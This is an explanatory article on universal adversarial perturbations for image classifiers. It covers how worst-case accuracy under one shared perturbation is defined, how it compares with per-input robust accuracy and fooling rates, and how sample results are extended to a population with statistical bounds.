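# Universal adversarial perturbations and worst-case accuracy under one shared perturbation

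## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and a single perturbation for every image

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small change to pixel values that, when added to many different images, makes a classifier mislabel a large share of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and its standard definition. A classifier's worst-case accuracy under a shared perturbation is the share of images in a set that it still labels correctly when an attacker adds the most damaging single change, below some size limit, to all of them. Attack experiments give an upper bound on this accuracy, mathematical proofs give a lower bound, and much of the research tries to narrow the gap between them.

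### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually scale each number to between 0 and 1, as Carlini and Wagner do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour images in ten classes. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers.

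The classifiers are neural networks, which pass this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, sums the products, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example with two inputs, 0 and 1, and all biases set to zero. The first set of weights turns the inputs into 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU changes to 1, 0 and 1. The second set turns those into 3, −2 and 8, which ReLU changes to 3, 0 and 8. A last layer combines these into one number per class.

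Real networks do the same thing with far more weights. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on a set of example images.

The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class. Many networks then apply a function called softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score, and softmax does not change which class that is.

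Robustness depends on how far the correct class is ahead of the others. A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) builds its proofs on margins. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 7 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 1 for "lorry". Its margin over "dog" is 2 and its margin over "lorry" is 6. With ten classes, an image has nine margins, and the network labels it correctly when all nine are positive, so an attacker only has to push one below zero. The network's decision boundary is the set of possible images for which the top two scores tie.

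### How big is a small change?

A perturbation is a list of numbers too, one for each number in the image, and the attacker applies it by addition: the image x becomes x + v. Without a size limit the exercise would be pointless, since a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a lorry. Researchers measure size with a norm, a rule that reduces the whole list to one number. Two norms dominate:

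- The largest-pixel-change norm, written L∞, is the biggest absolute value anywhere in the list: ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|.
- The Euclidean norm, written L2, is the square root of the sum of squares: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²).

The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation. Under the L∞ norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε.

A typical budget is 8/255. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which gives 256 brightness levels and a smallest step of 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by at most eight steps in either direction, or about 3% of the full range. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe in *RobustBench* (2020), uses 8/255 for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and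 0.5 for Euclidean ones. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, its L∞ budget is 4/255.

These budgets allow quite different perturbations. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit of 0.5. But the Euclidean limit would let an attacker change a single value by half its range. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and the budget. The pixel scale matters too, because some papers leave values between 0 and 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' L∞ limit of 10, for instance, is 10/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

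The choice of budget is a disputed convention. Croce and colleagues use values that should leave the true label of every image unchanged. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong for CIFAR-10 because even simple detectors can identify the altered images. Carlini and Wagner use three norms but acknowledge that no norm matches human perception exactly.

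### Attacking one image at a time

The older kind of attack computes a separate perturbation for each image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with barely perceptible alterations that change a network's prediction. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the perturbation v with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the network gives x + v that label and every pixel value of x + v stays between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly in general, so they approximated the solution numerically.

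Goodfellow and colleagues offered something much faster. Their fast gradient sign method starts from the gradient of the loss, a list which records, for each pixel value, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. The attacker then shifts every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

v = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L is the loss and y is the correct label. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. After each step, it recomputes the gradient and moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the fast method as the one-step case of this procedure.

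Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple network to explain why changes of 3% or less can matter. The network's score is a weighted sum of pixel values. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight, and the weights have average size m, then the score moves by ε × m × n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

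Most research assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients. An attacker without such access can sometimes train a substitute network and use the perturbations found on it against the original. The attacker must also have the image before the classifier does, with enough time to run the search, and this requirement is harder to meet. Each new image has a different gradient, so the attacker must run the search again.

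### One perturbation for every image

A universal attacker gives up the tailoring. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked for a single perturbation v that changes the network's label on most natural images. Write k(x) for the label that the network gives to image x, and μ for the distribution from which images come. Their definition has two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

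Condition 1 limits the size of the perturbation v, where ξ corresponds to the budget ε and the subscript p specifies the norm. Condition 2 sets a minimum for the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes when the attacker adds v. With δ = 0.2, v must change the label on at least 80% of images.

The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes, which can differ from the error rate. Suppose a network labels 90 out of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation changes 60 labels. Of those 60, 56 were right before and 4 were wrong, and one of the 4 changes to the right label. The fooling rate is 60%, but accuracy falls to 35%, so the error rate is 65%.

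Researchers also cannot check condition 2 directly, because it covers every image the distribution could produce. Instead, as *BackWeak* (2025) notes, they estimate the fooling rate on a finite dataset. *CaptionFool* (2026), a paper on attacks against image-captioning systems, still defines universal perturbations in almost the same way.

The universal attacker knows different things from the per-input one. In the threat model of Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, the attacker has full knowledge of the network but does not know which images the perturbation will meet. A sample of similar images has to stand in for them. The attacker looks for the one v, within the budget, that makes the average loss over that sample as large as possible:

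(1/m) · [ L(x₁ + v, y₁) + … + L(xₘ + v, yₘ) ]

This is harder than attacking one image, because a change that pushes one image towards a mistake may push another away from one, and the size of v is limited. The sample also has to be large enough for v to work on images outside it. But the attacker computes v only once, and can then attack a new image by adding v to it, without computing gradients or seeing the image beforehand.

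### Noise, patches and backdoor triggers

Several other things that people do to images look like universal perturbations and are easy to confuse with them.

An attacker computes a universal perturbation from the network, though it may look like random noise to a person. A random pattern that fills the L∞ budget would also be a shared perturbation if it were added to every image, but it would rarely be adversarial. In the weighted-sum network above, a random pattern pushes the score up at some pixels and down at others, and these contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, the typical leftover grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 55 times the effect of a single value, compared with 3,072 times for a pattern that matches the signs of the weights.

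An adversarial patch is closer to a universal perturbation. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) replace one area of the picture with a conspicuous pattern. They optimise the pattern over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it works in any scene, and in that sense it is universal too. However, a patch can change the pixels inside its area by any amount, whereas the usual universal perturbation changes nearly every pixel slightly. A patch is also not strictly a fixed addition, since the change to each pixel depends on its original value. The abbreviation "UAP" can be ambiguous, because the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) uses it to mean "universal adversarial patch".

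An attacker who uses a backdoor trigger interferes much earlier, during training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays an outsider to train a network or downloads one already trained. The outsider adds images to the training data, such as stop signs with a yellow sticky note and the label "speed limit". The finished network gives the attacker's label when the note appears but classifies ordinary pictures normally, so an accuracy check doesn't reveal the backdoor. This attacker can choose any pattern because training makes it work, whereas a universal attacker must find a pattern to which an honestly trained network is already vulnerable. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs of the latter kind "bugs in non-malicious models".

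When the classifier is in use, though, the two can be identical. A faint trigger added to every image is arithmetically a shared perturbation, which is why Zeng and colleagues use "universal perturbation" as an umbrella term for both. A proof that covers every perturbation within a budget therefore covers any additive trigger within that budget, however it was made.

### Why a separate measure?

The standard measure in robustness research is per-input robust accuracy, the share of images that a network labels correctly under every allowed perturbation, with each image facing its own worst one. This measure is sensible if the attacker can see each image and respond to it, but attackers often can't. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, argue that in many practical settings nobody could compute and apply a new perturbation in real time, so assuming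 such an attacker is overly conservative. Mummadi and colleagues give the example of a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens, which affects every frame in the same way.

Worst-case accuracy can be much lower when each image gets its own perturbation than when all images share one. For example, a network may label two images correctly, but the first label flips only if a certain pixel gets brighter, and the second only if the same pixel gets darker. An attacker who can perturb each image separately flips both labels, so accuracy is zero. A shared perturbation cannot brighten and darken the same pixel at once, so at least one label stays correct and accuracy is at least 50%. Any method that examines the images separately will miss this difference. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) makes the same point about proofs, which must account for the fact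 that the images share a perturbation.

A researcher can use the 2016 definition of a universal perturbation to check whether a particular perturbation reaches a chosen fooling rate. The definition does not give the worst-case accuracy, because another perturbation of the same size might reduce accuracy far more.

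## How worst-case accuracy under a shared perturbation is defined

To find the worst case, a researcher has to compare every perturbation within the budget, and the formula for doing so needs only the margins introduced above. Take n images x₁, …, xₙ. Let cᵢ(v) be 1 if the network labels xᵢ + v correctly, meaning that all its margins are positive, and 0 if it does not. The accuracy under v is the average of these ones and zeros. Zeng and colleagues define the worst case as the lowest such average:

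worst-case shared accuracy = min over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of (1/n) · [ c₁(v) + … + cₙ(v) ]

In principle, a researcher could measure the accuracy with each allowed v added to all the images, then take the lowest result. But there are far too many perturbations to try, and the exact calculation is very hard even for one image.

Per-input robust accuracy uses the same ingredients in a different order:

per-input robust accuracy = (1/n) · [ min c₁(v₁) + … + min cₙ(vₙ) ], with a separate minimum over ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ ε for each image

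In the per-input case, the attacker minimises accuracy on each image before the researcher averages over images, so every image can have a different perturbation. Xu and Singh describe the same contrast in terms of loss, which the attacker wants to raise. The per-input problem takes the expected value of each input's maximum loss, while the universal problem finds the maximum expected loss under one shared perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues call these two quantities "adversarial risk" and "universal adversarial risk". If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, each risk is 1 minus the corresponding accuracy.

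### Four images and one number

A small example shows how far apart these figures can be. Suppose the perturbation is a single number d, which the attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1. The network has two classes, cat and dog, so each image has only one margin.

| Image | Correct label | Margin | The network is right when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.5 + d | d > −0.5 |
| B | dog | 0.5 − d | d < 0.5 |
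| C | cat | 0.8 + d | d > −0.8 |
| D | dog | 0.8 − d | d < 0.8 |

With d = 0, all four margins are positive. Clean accuracy is therefore 100%, which describes the network when nothing disturbs its input.

Now suppose that a faulty camera adds a random d, with every value from −1 to 1 equally likely. The network labels A and B correctly 75% of the time each, and C and D 90% of the time, so accuracy under this undirected noise averages 82.5%. The average would be the same if the camera chose a new d for every image, because each image's chance of being labeled correctly would not change. Sharing d does change how often extreme outcomes occur. The network would mislabel all four images about once in 1,600 attempts if each image had a separate random value, but never if they shared one.

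An attacker who must use one d for all the images does best with a value of at least 0.8, which makes both dogs fail, or at most −0.8, which makes both cats fail. Either choice leaves an accuracy of 50%, which is the worst-case shared accuracy. No d can lower it further, because A fails only when d is −0.5 or less and B only when d is 0.5 or more, so at least one of them is always classified correctly. The same is true of C and D. An attacker who stopped searching at d = 0.6 would measure the accuracy under that perturbation correctly as 75%, but this overestimates the network's worst-case accuracy.

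If the attacker can choose d separately for each picture, it can use d = −1 for the cats and d = 1 for the dogs. The classifier then gets all four pictures wrong, so per-input robust accuracy is 0%.

### Why the shared figure is never the lower one

The proof takes two lines:

1. For every image i and every allowed v, min cᵢ ≤ cᵢ(v), because v is one of the perturbations that the minimum covers.
2. Averaging over the images gives per-input robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under v, and since this holds for every allowed v, it holds for the most damaging one.

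Mummadi and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for risks by contradiction. If a universal attacker could do more damage than a per-input attacker, then the per-input attacker could copy the universal perturbation onto every image and do just as well. They also prove a bound on the other side. As long as the attacker may choose to change nothing, the worst case cannot be better than the clean one. Together these give:

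per-input robust accuracy ≤ worst-case shared accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

In the four-image example, the three figures are 0%, 50% and 100%. As Zeng and colleagues point out, any proven lower bound on per-input accuracy is also a valid lower bound on shared accuracy, though it may be very conservative.

The two worst-case figures are equal when a single allowed perturbation defeats every image that the attacker could defeat separately. This is trivially true if the set has only one image or the attacker can't defeat any of them. It is also true of the two cats alone, since d = −0.8 defeats both. In any two-class network whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, it is true of any set of images from one class, because they all have the same worst perturbation, which moves each pixel against the sign of its weight. Images of the other class need the opposite perturbation.

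In general, if the attacker can defeat V of the n images one at a time, but at most M of them with a single perturbation, the gap between the two accuracies is (V − M)/n. In the example V is 4 and M is 2, so the gap is 50 percentage points. If there were 100 images and each could be defeated, but no perturbation defeated more than one, per-input robust accuracy would be 0% and worst-case shared accuracy would be 99%. So when a network's per-input accuracy is low, we can infer very little from the inequality alone about how robust the network is to shared perturbations.

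### Fooling rate and accuracy

Many attack papers report a fooling rate instead of an accuracy. The fooling rate is the fraction of inputs whose predicted label changes under the perturbation. A researcher can compute it without knowing the correct labels, but it does not determine the accuracy because it does not measure whether the predictions are correct.

Suppose that a network labels 70 out of 100 images correctly, and a perturbation then changes 80 labels. In the worst case for the network, the 80 include all 70 correct ones, and the other 10 go from one wrong label to another. Accuracy is then 0%. In the best case, the 80 include all 30 images that were wrong, and every one of them moves to its correct label. The remaining 50 changes spoil correct labels, which leaves 20 of those intact, so accuracy is 20 + 30 = 50%. A clean accuracy of 70% and a fooling rate of 80% are thus compatible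 with any accuracy from 0% to 50%. (With only two classes the minimum is 10%, because a wrong label that changes must become right.)

For a clean accuracy a and a fooling rate r, both written as fractions, the lowest possible accuracy under the perturbation is a − r, or zero if that is negative. The highest is the smaller of a + r and 2 − a − r. If the network classifies every clean input correctly, both limits equal 1 − r. The ambiguity between the limits matters most for networks with modest clean accuracy, including many that researchers test on ImageNet.

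Papers also define the fooling rate differently, so a reader comparing two of them has to check the formulas. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against systems that recognise targets in radar images, defines it as the share of correctly labelled images that become wrong. If that rate were 80% in the example above, 14 of the 70 correct images would stay correct, and between 0 and 30 of the other images could become correct, so accuracy would lie between 14% and 44%. *CaptionFool* uses the label-change formula but describes it as "misclassification". Xu and Singh use both ideas. They call a perturbation adversarial for an image if the resulting label is not the true one, but they set the threshold for a universal perturbation on the probability that the label changes.

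### Images that the network already gets wrong

The same question comes up for worst-case accuracy itself. Add two more images to the example, both of which the network mislabels when d = 0:

- E, a cat, with margin −0.2 + d
- F, a dog, with margin −0.2 − d

Clean accuracy is now 4 out of 6, or 67%. If d = 0.3, E becomes correct and nothing else changes, so the fooling rate is 17% and accuracy rises to 83%.

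At d = 0.8, B and D fail as before, F stays wrong, and E is still correct. The network classifies three of the six images correctly, and no other allowed d gives a lower number, so the worst-case shared accuracy is 50%. E counts as correct even though the network misclassified it before the attack, because the formula compares the true label only with the network's label for the perturbed image, not the clean one.

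To measure how many correct predictions survive the attack, one might count only the images classified correctly both before and after it. At d = 0.8 those are A and C, two out of six, or 33%. A third option is to remove E and F beforehand, which gives the original 50%, but out of four images instead of six. For per-input robust accuracy, the first two conventions give the same result, because a per-input attacker can leave an image unchanged if the network already mislabels it, so that image always counts as a failure.

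### Choices that change the number

"Worst-case accuracy" is not a fixed property of a network, because several decisions go into it. The most obvious is the budget. A larger budget still allows every perturbation that a smaller one did, so the worst case can only stay the same or get worse. For the original four images:

| Largest allowed size of d | Worst-case shared accuracy | Per-input robust accuracy |
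|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.8 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.8 or more | 50% | 0% |

Real networks can lose accuracy quickly as the budget grows. Zeng and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They could guarantee 95% accuracy under any shared perturbation at a budget of 4/255, 86% at 6/255 and 63% at 8/255. These are lower bounds, so the true worst-case accuracy may fall more slowly.

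Mummadi and colleagues instead measure robustness as the smallest budget at which a shared perturbation can cause a given error rate. In the four-image example, the smallest budget is 0.5 for 25% errors and 0.8 for 50%, and no budget reaches 75%. For a network with 93.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, they found a shared perturbation of size 14.9, on the scale from 0 to 255, that caused 75% errors. A better search might find a smaller one, so 14.9 is an upper bound on the network's robustness.

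The choice of norm can change which network looks most vulnerable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked six ImageNet networks, first with a Euclidean limit of 2,000 and then with a largest-pixel-change limit of 10, again on the 0-to-255 scale. VGG-16 had the highest fooling rate on new images under the Euclidean limit, at 90.3%, but the second lowest under the other limit, at 78.3%. The rates are not directly comparable across norms, but VGG-16's change in rank shows that a network's result under one norm is a poor guide to its result under another.

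Worst-case shared accuracy also depends on which images share the perturbation and how many there are. Images A and C alone give 0%, whereas A and B alone give 50%. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), which is about removing backdoors from networks, counts only images outside the backdoor's target class. This suits backdoor removal, since a trigger that makes the network answer "speed limit" does no harm on a picture of a speed-limit sign. But including such images would raise the accuracy, so a figure that excludes them is not comparable with one that covers every class.

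Worst-case accuracy also depends on what counts as an error. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one specific label. On images outside the target class, every targeted success is also an ordinary error, so the worst-case targeted success rate cannot exceed the worst-case error rate. The difference can be large, as Mummadi and colleagues found when they attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. A shared perturbation of size 8.5 was enough to make 95% of the pixel labels wrong, but they needed one of size 19.92 to make at least 95% of the labels match those of a particular other street scene.

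Even with all of this fixed, two sensible measures can give opposite impressions. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) describes attacks on a detector of AI-generated images. A single perturbation, confined to a band of the picture, made the detector accept about 35% of the fakes as real, yet its AUC was still 0.923 out of 1. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image, so it depends only on the order of the scores. It can stay high even when an attack pushes many fakes below the detector's cut-off, as long as they still score above most real images. The 35% is more relevant to someone who relies on the detector to block fakes.

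Similarly, the perturbation that produces the highest loss may not produce the lowest accuracy, which matters because most attacks maximise loss. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and it has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation reduces this probability to 0.001 for one of four images and leaves the others at 0.9. The average loss is about 1.81, and accuracy is 75%. Another perturbation reduces the probability to 0.4 for all four images. With two classes, the network then misclassifies every image, but the average loss is only 0.92. An attacker who maximises the loss would choose the first perturbation, even though the second reduces accuracy to zero.

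Mummadi and colleagues call this a "winner-takes-all" tendency and cap each image's loss at −log 0.2, or about 1.61. In the example, the cap cuts the first perturbation's average loss to 0.48 and leaves the second's at 0.92, so the attacker now prefers the second, which is more damaging. The cap improves the search, but the attacker still isn't directly minimizing accuracy.

### Misread digits and worst-case Hamming distance

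For some applications, counting errors is more natural than reporting a percentage. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* considers a network that reads a string of binary digits, one image per digit, from a faulty input device that distorts every image in the same way. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. If the true string is 0110 and the network reads 0011, the distance is 2.

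The worst-case Hamming distance is the largest distance that any allowed shared distortion can cause. For a string of k digits:

worst-case Hamming distance = k − min over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of [ c₁(v) + … + cₖ(v) ]

This distance is k times the worst-case error rate, so it contains the same information as worst-case shared accuracy. If A, B, C and D were pictures of digits with the margins given earlier, the worst-case distance would be 2. An analyst who ignored the shared distortion could guarantee only that the distance is at most 4, which is true of any two strings of four digits.

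An upper bound on the distance gives a lower bound on accuracy, because accuracy falls as the distance grows. For strings of 20 digits, one network and a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the paper reports an average upper bound of 12 misread digits from a method that treats the images separately. The paper's own method, which accounts for the shared distortion, lowers the bound to 3. This raises the guaranteed accuracy from 40% to 85% with no change to the network or the distortion.

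A weaker question is whether any shared perturbation makes all k images fail. In the four-image example none does, but one can still make half the labels wrong. Worst-case accuracy can therefore be very low even with a guarantee that the images won't all fail at once.

Hamming distance also treats all positions alike. If the string is a 20-digit binary number, an error in the last digit changes its value by 1, but an error in the first changes it by 524,288. The paper therefore also mentions the absolute difference between the true number and the number the network reads, which its framework can bound too.

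### What an average can hide

Accuracy counts all images equally, so it doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one class. At d = 0.8, the four-image network labels every cat correctly and every dog wrongly, which makes it useless for finding dogs. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as if it had labeled half the cats and half the dogs correctly.

Real shared perturbations also affect classes unevenly. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a standard network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, and its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 20.9%. Accuracy dropped for all ten classes except "bird". This is roughly what to expect if the perturbation pushes most images towards "bird", which would not harm accuracy on birds. The classes are equally large, so if accuracy on birds was around 90%, birds contributed about 9 of the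 20.9 percentage points, and the other nine classes averaged about 13%.

An attacker can also deliberately make accuracy fall much more on some classes than on others. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) looks for shared perturbations that cause errors on a chosen group of classes and affect the rest as little as possible, because a network that fails on everything soon arouses suspicion. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy on the seven targeted classes fell from 90.8% to 9.5%, while accuracy on the other three fell only from 93.6% to 88.9%. Overall accuracy works out at about 33%, which is far from the figure for either group.

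The effect is stronger when there are many classes. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues targeted three aircraft classes with a budget of 15 on the 0-to-255 scale. For the ResNet-152 network, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 7.3% on the aircraft classes and from 78.3% to 62.2% on the other 997. Overall accuracy ends up at about 62%, and the aircraft classes account for only about a quarter of a percentage point of the drop because they are such a small part of the total.

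This perturbation leaves 62% accuracy overall but makes the network almost useless for aircraft. Worst-case shared accuracy would not reveal it, because other perturbations lower overall accuracy much further. With a smaller budget of 10, the same researchers found one that changed 90.2% of this network's labels. Since clean accuracy is about 78%, the formula given earlier puts accuracy under that perturbation at 32% at most. The minimum over all perturbations is therefore 32% or lower.

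Averaging the per-class results, as *SAIPAS* does with its fooling rate, solves part of the problem by keeping large classes from outweighing small ones. If a model classifies all 90 cats in a test set correctly but misclassifies all 10 dogs, its plain accuracy is 90%, while the average of its two class accuracies is 50%. With 1,000 classes of equal size, however, the class average equals plain accuracy.

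A more direct remedy is to compute a separate worst case for each class. Only images of the same class must then share a perturbation, so the result lies between the per-input and fully shared figures. In the four-image example, it is 0% for cats and 0% for dogs. When Benz and colleagues made one perturbation per class for their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to around 10% or less in every class, including "bird". They note that an attacker could not carry out this attack as it stands without knowing each image's correct class before choosing a perturbation.

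## From a sample of images to all images

Every worst-case accuracy described so far applies to a particular set of k images that must share one perturbation. A classifier in use will receive other images, so researchers need a way to generalise from the images they have analysed. The sets they analyse are usually small because the calculation time grows quickly with k. In timings from *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, the method of Zeng and colleagues took about 3.5 seconds to prove a lower bound for a CIFAR-10 network on 10 images, and 92 seconds on 25.

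### What the set size does

For a set S of k images from a dataset of n images, W(S) is the worst-case shared accuracy on S alone. We average W(S) over all such sets.

At k = 1, each image has a perturbation to itself, so the average is per-input robust accuracy. At k = n there is only one set, the whole dataset, and the result is the quantity wanted. The four-image example shows what happens in between:

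| k | Worst-case accuracy of each set | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 for every image | 0 |
| 2 | 0 for the two cats and for the two dogs, 1/2 for the four mixed pairs | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 for all four sets | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The average can stay level as k grows, but it never falls. To prove this, take any set S of k images, with k at least 2, and let v be the perturbation that does the most damage to S as a whole. Leaving out one image at a time gives k smaller sets, each with k − 1 images. Every image of S appears in all but one of them, so the accuracy under v on S is exactly the average of the accuracies under v on the smaller sets. But each smaller set T has a worst perturbation of its own, which does at least as much damage to T as v does. Therefore:

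W(S) ≥ average of W(T) over the k sets T that leave out one image of S

Averaging both sides over every set S of size k turns the right-hand side into the average for k − 1, because each set of size k − 1 appears there equally often.

Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, used the same leave-one-out argument for planning problems, such as how much capacity to build in a power system when future demand is uncertain. A planner who optimises against a few sampled scenarios gets a result that is too optimistic on average. They attribute this to "inside information" about which scenarios will occur. An attacker who has only k images has the same advantage, which shrinks as k grows because the perturbation has to work on more images at once.

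### Small sets give pessimistic scores

The average worst-case accuracy over small sets is therefore a valid lower bound on worst-case accuracy for the whole dataset, though it may be well below the true value. Xu and Singh prove that researchers can get such a bound without examining every possible set, by splitting the dataset into batches of equal size and averaging the batches' worst-case accuracies. The bound holds because the worst perturbation for the whole dataset can't reduce accuracy on any batch more than that batch's own worst perturbation does. It involves no probability because the batches cover every image in the dataset.

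However, the score depends on how the dataset is divided into batches. The four-image dataset scores 0 if the batches are A with C and B with D, but 1/2, the true value, if they are A with B and C with D. Batches that contain a single class tend to give low scores, so it makes sense to shuffle a dataset before dividing it.

Scores with different k are not comparable. Xu and Singh use sets of 5 images. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* mostly uses 20 for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, and Zeng and colleagues mostly use 100. If one paper reports 40% with k = 5 and another reports 45% with k = 20, the second paper's network may still be weaker.

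### From a sample to the population

A dataset is only a sample from a population, meaning all the images that the same source could produce. It is more useful to know how a network would do on the population than on the sample. Zeng and colleagues give a guarantee about performance on the population, which holds with a chosen probability.

Let U(v) be the probability that the network correctly labels a random image from the population after the attacker adds v. The population has a worst allowed perturbation, v\*, which makes U(v) as small as possible. Nobody knows what v\* is, but the argument doesn't require it. Suppose that a researcher draws n images independently from the population and proves a lower bound on their worst-case shared accuracy. Then:

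1. The accuracy under v\* on the sample is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and its expected value is U(v\*). It is therefore unlikely to be much higher than U(v\*).
2. The sample's worst-case accuracy is a minimum over all allowed perturbations. One of these is v\*, so the minimum is no higher than the sample's accuracy under v\*.
3. The proven lower bound is no higher than the sample's worst-case accuracy.

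Putting these together, the proven bound is unlikely to be much higher than U(v\*), and so subtracting a small correction from it gives a lower bound for the population. (Zeng and colleagues apply the first step to the images that they can prove correct under v\*, which leads to the same result.)

The argument uses randomness only in the first step, and only for v\*, which does not depend on the sample. It therefore does not need a guarantee that the sample represents the population well for all of the infinitely many allowed perturbations at once, which would require a much larger correction. The bound still holds if accuracy under some other perturbation is unusually high or low on the sample. A misleadingly damaging perturbation can only lower the sample's minimum, which makes the bound more cautious.

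The correction comes from Bennett's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. Zeng and colleagues call it t\*. If ξ is the accepted probability of being wrong, then t\* is the solution t of this equation:

(1 + 4t) · ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) · ln(1/ξ)

The 4s appear because a value that is always 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. For 90% confidence, ξ is 0.1, and the equation gives:

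| Number of images | Correction t\* |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.115 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 |

With 5 images the correction is 62 percentage points, so even a perfect score on the sample guarantees only 38% for the population. For large samples, t\* is close to √(ln(1/ξ)/(2n)), so halving it takes about four times as many images. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler tool, gives this square root as a valid correction. This correction is slightly smaller than t\*, at 0.107 for 100 images, so researchers could use it instead without weakening the guarantee.

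Raising the confidence level increases the correction only modestly. Going from 90% to 99% doubles ln(1/ξ), which has the same effect on t\* as halving the number of images. With 1,000 images, the correction rises from 3.5 to about 4.9 points.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with a network trained on MNIST and a budget of 6/255. They conclude from 1,000 images, with at least 90% confidence, that the network's accuracy on the population is above 84.73% under any allowed shared perturbation. The confidence level means that if many researchers each drew 1,000 images and followed the same steps, at least 90% of them would obtain a true bound.

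Adding back the correction gives a certified accuracy of about 88.2% on the 1,000 images. On sets of 100, the same network's certified accuracy averaged 78.67%, and a single set with that score would guarantee only about 67% for the population. The larger sample therefore improves the guarantee by roughly 17 points, about 8 from the smaller correction and the rest from the higher certified accuracy. The monotonicity result predicts that certified accuracy will tend to rise with the size of the set, but chance may also have contributed to the increase, since the scores for sets of 100 had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

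The correction deals only with sampling. A loose proof may still fail to certify images that no shared perturbation could harm. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) presents a verifier, *RABBit*, that aims at tighter proofs for k images and relies on Zeng and colleagues' theorem to extend the results to the population.

### Certified accuracy at different set sizes

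The monotonicity proof also applies to certified accuracy if, for each image and each perturbation, whether the proof method certifies the image does not depend on which other images are in the set. Zeng and colleagues' method satisfies this condition. The method in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* does not, because it improves its bounds by analysing together a few images chosen from each set, at most six in these experiments.

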